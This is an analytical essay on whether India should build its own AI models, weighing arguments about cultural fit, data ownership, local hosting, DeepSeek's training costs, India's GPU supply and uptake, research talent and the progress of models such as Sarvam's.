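Khan and Khapra distinguish an "Indic" model, which can write in Indian languages, from an "Indian" one, which also understands what people mean. They point out that calling someone an owl is a compliment in English but an insult in Hindi. Shaastra reports a similar problem with *hari ba*, the Ho people's name for an edible yellow flower. When a user asks how to cook it, an AI model suggests a vegetable stir-fry with a similar name. Karya has collected some of the Ho people's recipes. Chopra adds that advice to take Tylenol is useless to an Indian farmer who cannot buy it under that name.

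Most of these failures come from missing data and poor testing. Any developer, Indian or foreign, could fix the *hari ba* answer by training on the recipes Karya collected, and would get it wrong without them. Indian models also do not serve every Indian culture equally. Ho is not among the 22 scheduled languages, and Chameli, a Ho community worker, told Shaastra that young people were abandoning it for Hindi and Santali because those are easier to use online. A national model that worked well in the scheduled languages could speed up that shift.

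Ownership does give the power to decide what counts as a correct answer. Ravindran and Narayanan want AI systems in India to respect the country's officially recognised borders, some of which its neighbours dispute. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs BharatGen, wants Indian control over the "values embedded in post-training", the stage at which developers shape how a model responds. Whether users benefit depends on who exercises that control, because a government may prefer answers that its citizens would not choose.

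### Security and the "digital colony"

Kant's security argument is mainly about tampering and public services that come to depend on AI. Shaastra reports that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and that Indian developers and policy analysts responded by calling for independent AI. An Indian ministry that had built a service on those models would have lost that service. This is the strongest evidence for Kant's position, though it concerns access to models and has no bearing on who owns the data.

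Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, combined the two concerns at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth. India risked becoming a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Kant had used similar language early in 2025, but Raghavan was not referring to him.

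The comparison is only partly right, because cotton sent to Lancashire was gone, whereas a conversation can train models in two countries at once. In practice, OpenAI keeps the conversations and doesn't share them with Indian developers, so India loses the use of data that it could in theory share. Raghavan also sells an alternative to foreign models, and he conceded in the same speech that those models "have become better in Indian languages".

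A country can protect itself without building every model it uses. Ravindran and Narayanan would use Indian models for national security, healthcare and government, and global ones for less sensitive work. BharatGen has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to train a shared base model while each keeps its own data and computing power and makes its own version. Neither plan would end India's dependence on imported chips. The Singapore research institute ISAS (2026) lists this dependence as a weakness, alongside India's advantage in data.

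### What local hosting would secure

OpenAI is already moving part of the way, for commercial reasons, towards the local hosting that Kant wants India to require. It is developing data-centre capacity with the Tata Group for what OpenAI (2026) calls "data residency, security, and long-term domestic capability". The first stage is 100 megawatts, which could grow to a gigawatt.

Besides bringing investment, a hosting rule would make it easier for Indian courts and regulators to reach the data. It would do much less about control of the model:

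| Arrangement | Can user data stay in India? | Can a foreign owner withdraw the model? | Can India trace the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed foreign model, run abroad | No | Yes | No |
| Closed foreign model, run in India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open foreign model, run by an Indian company | Yes | Not once downloaded | Rarely |
| Model trained in India | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer keeps records |

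An order like the one in June would probably apply to a model in a Mumbai data centre as much as to one in Virginia, because that order restricted who could use the model and the American owner would still have to obey. Running an open model on Indian machines avoids that danger and costs far less than training a new one, but it doesn't remove the risk of tampering that worries Kant. Sarvam offers something close to this through Token Factory, a service it opened on the day of Raghavan's speech. It gives developers access to Sarvam's own models and to global ones on GPUs in India.

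## Can India leapfrog with the compute and talent it has?

Kant sees India's late start in AI as an advantage. He says that first movers never win the race, citing Google, which overtook earlier search engines. He also points to digital payments, where India skipped stages that richer countries went through, and to DeepSeek, which he takes as proof that good models can be cheap. He adds that India has 500,000 engineers and no shortage of money.

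Payments are the weakest of these precedents. Millions of Indians went from cash to paying by phone without owning a credit card, but a payment system does not go out of date the way a language model does. India also built only part of the system. It designed the rules and the switch, while the phones' chips and operating systems came mostly from abroad. If payments are a guide to AI, they support building shared services on other countries' models at least as much as building Indian models.

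Google built its own technology, but it had a better way of ranking web pages, and it started in 1998, when a few graduate students could still afford the computers they needed to compete. Most late entrants to search failed. Entering late helps a company that has a good idea and the resources to carry it out, which in AI are researchers and computing power.

### What DeepSeek's model cost

DeepSeek is a closer precedent because it was a latecomer in AI itself. NITI Aayog (2025), which Kant used to run, also concluded from DeepSeek's success that strong models need far fewer resources than people had thought.

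Kant put DeepSeek's spending at $4.5 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors in January 2025. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to initial training, and the rest to training the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report notes, and also salaries, data and the further training that produced R1. DeepSeek also had a head start, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been collecting thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

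Many comparisons don't account for these omissions. Global Policy's *Becoming “Global AI garage” or “Digital colony?* (2025), which George Mason University has republished, compares DeepSeek's $5.5 million with $6.6 billion for ChatGPT. The second figure matches what OpenAI raised in a single funding round in October 2024, so the comparison is between one training run and a whole company's funding.

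Sarvam's case suggests how much compute a final-run figure can leave out. The IndiaAI Mission granted the company 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. If Sarvam kept them all running continuously, it used about 17.9 million GPU-hours, more than six times DeepSeek's total. Its two main models are much smaller than V3. By the rule of six operations per token for each parameter used on that token, their initial training took about 9.5 × 10²³ operations, against 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. At DeepSeek's speed, those two runs would have needed about 0.8 million GPU-hours, less than 5% of the grant. The rest would have gone to experiments, failed runs, later training and other models, or been left unused.

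Kant attributes DeepSeek's low cost to open source. Publishing V3 cannot have made it cheaper to train, since DeepSeek had already spent the money. But the company did learn from published research. Batra, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says that R1 draws on Meta's open model Llama. That is true of some small versions released alongside R1, but the main model is built on V3, which DeepSeek trained itself.

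Most of the saving came from engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data. Openness matters more for the next developer, because an Indian team can read how DeepSeek did all this and copy it if it has people who can make the methods work.

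### How many GPUs India has, and how many it uses

In December 2025 Kant compared India's 30,000 GPUs with the roughly five million in OpenAI and Nvidia's plans, a ratio of 167 to one. The latest exact official count, which a minister gave Parliament in March, is 38,231, according to IANS (2026). That lowers the ratio to about 131 to one. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's chips were planned for the coming years and India's figure covers only the Mission's pool. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more GPU capacity in India than anyone else, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science, but that capacity is foreign-owned.

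The centre's researchers are more concerned that India spreads its GPUs thinly. They estimate that training a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, can need 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs working together in a single run. The Mission's pool belongs to more than a dozen companies, and its largest known grant to one developer is the 4,096 GPUs given to Sarvam. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. India has enough GPUs to repeat DeepSeek's run several times, but it would have to concentrate them to attempt a frontier run.

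Developers use little of the compute India has. In July 2026 the IT minister told Parliament that the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The whole GPU pool could deliver those hours in ten days.

That total probably doesn't include all the foundation-model teams. Sarvam's grant alone was almost twice as large, and the government's replies list the models and the 237 projects separately without saying whether they overlap. The 9.3 million GPU-hours would cover a little over three runs like DeepSeek's, but they don't measure all the computing power India has put into models. They are a better guide to what ordinary users received. The average project got about 39,000 GPU-hours, roughly enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model once on a trillion tokens. Even with Sarvam's six months added, the total is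 only about a month of the pool's capacity.

"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," an official says in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government now plans to let the companies that supply the chips sell GPU time to customers abroad. In the next round, which covers another 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to Indian users as they apply.

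The low demand more likely means that few Indian teams are ready to train large models than that compute is too expensive, since prices are low by international standards. But price may explain some of it. The official rate of ₹65 an hour is an average after subsidy, and the chips best suited to training cost more. Bidders offered the H100 at around ₹140, which the standard 40% subsidy would reduce to ₹84. Applicants for a subsidy also have to wait for a committee that reviews requests in batches.

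Money isn't the immediate limit either, though for a less encouraging reason than the one Kant gives. India may have spent only a small part of what it promised. By February 2026 the government agency that runs the Mission had received ₹401 crore of the ₹10,372 crore budget, according to veda.ng, a personal website that cites a reply in Parliament.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

A latecomer does gain from falling prices. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

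This supports Kant if the aim is to match older models. Work that needs ₹1,300 of computing this year might need ₹100 next year. Last year's best model may be good enough to explain a fraction to a schoolchild or read out advice on rice. The trend doesn't bring India nearer to the frontier, because the leading companies benefit from the same savings and spend them on better models. It is also less useful to a ministry that wants AI for defence, where an opponent may have the newest model.

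Epoch AI's example also concerns the price of using a model, and a country can benefit from lower prices without building anything. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, draws a different conclusion from the same trend. He writes that computing power takes over 40% of the Mission's budget although it is the one ingredient that would get cheaper without India's help, and that the money would do more good if spent on data in Indian languages. He is right that a GPU loses its value quickly and a good set of Santali recordings does not. But engineers learn to train large models by training them, so a team that waits for cheaper chips also delays that learning.

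### Engineers and researchers

Kant's figure of 500,000 is low if he means people who work with AI. The industry association NASSCOM put their number at 600,000 to 650,000 in 2022 and expected it to pass 1.25 million by 2027, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament. But DeepSeek had about 200 employees. India needs a few hundred people with rare skills to build a model like V3, and the size of its software industry is weak evidence of whether it has them.

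In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Suri (2025) argues that India doesn't have enough AI talent. The paper is about Indian policy in general, not Kant. Suri finds that most of India's AI workforce applies existing technology, while many of its best researchers take a first degree in India, go abroad for graduate study and stay there. In 2019 nearly all of India's leading AI researchers worked abroad, but by 2022 almost 20% had stayed in India.

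Suri connects this with how little India spends on research. The country spends about 0.6% of GDP on research and development, compared with 3% to 4% in countries known for innovation. Business pays for only 36% of India's total, compared with about 70% in the United States. The government set aside ₹990 crore over five years for three AI research centres, or roughly $7 million a year for each. In the 2010s, India ranked fourth in the world for AI papers published but fifteenth for citations. Suri also thinks the government has focused too much on chips and too little on data and research, and the unused GPU-hours reported since then support this view.

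The Mission's own training programme has started slowly. It is meant to support 13,500 students over five years. By July 2026, almost halfway through, it had awarded 686 fellowships, about 5% of the target.

Researchers also need to know that the money will still be there in five years, so critics object to a policy that reacts to events. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made that complaint about India in 2024, before DeepSeek was famous. *Global Policy* repeated it in 2025, asking whether India would become an "AI garage" that builds tools for developing countries or a "digital colony" that depends on others. The best evidence for the complaint is that the IT ministry asked for proposals for Indian models ten days after DeepSeek released R1, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. But the cabinet had approved money for such models ten months earlier, so DeepSeek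 mainly sped up a plan the government already had.

India's existing AI companies show where its skills lie. Using data from September 2025, the Centre for Society and Policy counted about 276 Indian firms that work on AI models in some way. Around 240 make tools for developers, such as software that tests or monitors models, and only a few train large models. The centre's researchers warn that India could become mainly a hub for tools and applications. They recommend a separate programme for small, specialised models, which cost less to train and can run on a hospital's or bank's own machines. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing in India, supported the project, but the advice still suits a country with many engineers and scattered GPUs.

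### What India has built

By November 2026 the government had approved 20 models from 12 developers. The plans in this table come mostly from the Centre for Society and Policy, and the releases from Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) and official statements.

| Developer | Planned size, in parameters | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 120 billion | Models with 105 and 30 billion, released in February 2026 |
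| BharatGen | 2 billion to 1 trillion | Several multilingual models released |
| Soket | 120 billion | EKA-1 released |
| Gnani | 14 billion, for voice | Speech-to-speech model released, others due by early 2028 |
| ZenteiQ | 8 to 80 billion, for science | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B released |
| Fractal | Up to 70 billion, for reasoning | Due by early 2028 |
| Tech Mahindra | 8 billion, mainly for Hindi dialects | Due by early 2028 |

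Sarvam is furthest ahead, and more is known about its costs than about anyone else's. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that its computing bill was ₹246.71 crore (about $28 million) and that a subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, although teams building foundation models can have the whole bill paid. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government's computing support could convert into shares. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million.

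In April 2025 Sarvam AI promised a model within six months, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* (2025). The model took about ten. Four months is a short delay for a project of this kind, but if prices fall 13-fold a year, the cost of a given score drops by more than half in that time.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two models trained from scratch in India, the larger on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller on 16 trillion. In the company's own tests, the larger one beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model of the same size, on almost everything except fixing software. It ranked lower in independent testing by Artificial Analysis, whose *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives it 18 points on an index that combines several tests, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.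 Sarvam's model did better than GLM-4.5-Air on some tasks that involve using tools, but it scored 1.5% on a hard test of computer work where the Chinese model scored 20.5%. It also tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It uses about 10 billion parameters per token, slightly fewer than GLM-4.5-Air, which makes it a little cheaper to run, but gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5 billion.

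Chariot-1, released in late November, is harder to judge because its launch statement didn't include its size, computing budget or funding. IANS reports that its developer was among the first four teams the Mission selected. Those were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, so Chariot is probably a new name for one of them. The model's most interesting idea is a shared alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters, so that a model can transfer what it learns from one script to another. Chariot says this improves results in Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same computing power. A latecomer needs ideas like this, but the gain is small beside a yearly 13-fold fall in costs. The method is also open source, so foreign companies can use it too.

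### Using models or building them

In Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious foundation model. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI, but that it was their job to try anyway. In Delhi again in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success, he said that people had taken the remark out of context and that India should be one of the leaders of the AI revolution. OpenAI had a commercial interest in both answers, since it gains from discouraging rivals and from pleasing a large market. On the evidence so far, Altman's first answer was too pessimistic about building a usable model but roughly right about competing with the leaders. Sarvam spent nearly three times Anandan's $10 million on computing alone and is still well behind them.

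Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, has made the most prominent Indian case against building large models. In 2024 he argued that India should leave that expense to the "big boys" of Silicon Valley, and use their models to generate training data and build small models for Indian needs. He was not responding to Kant, and the two agree that AI should above all be useful to ordinary Indians.

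Sarvam answers that doing every stage itself gave it "direct control over data quality, training dynamics, and capability development". Its results give this some support. Its earlier model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral, scored 8 on Artificial Analysis' index, and the new 30-billion-parameter model scored 12 with a fraction of the active parameters. But a developer who wanted the best Indian assistant this year could start from gpt-oss-120B, which already scores 33, and train it further on Indian languages. Nilekani has the better argument for quality today. The case for Sarvam's approach depends on what its engineers have learned and whether their next model closes the gap.

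The government is leaning towards the builders. In November 2026 officials told Business Standard that they might ask critical departments, including those in defence and aerospace, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but did not name the models or the tests. The independent scores for Sarvam in April do not support that claim for general-purpose models. A ban would protect those departments if a foreign government cut off access, and it would give Indian developers the steady customers they badly need. Until Indian models improve, it would also leave the armed forces with weaker AI than they could buy.
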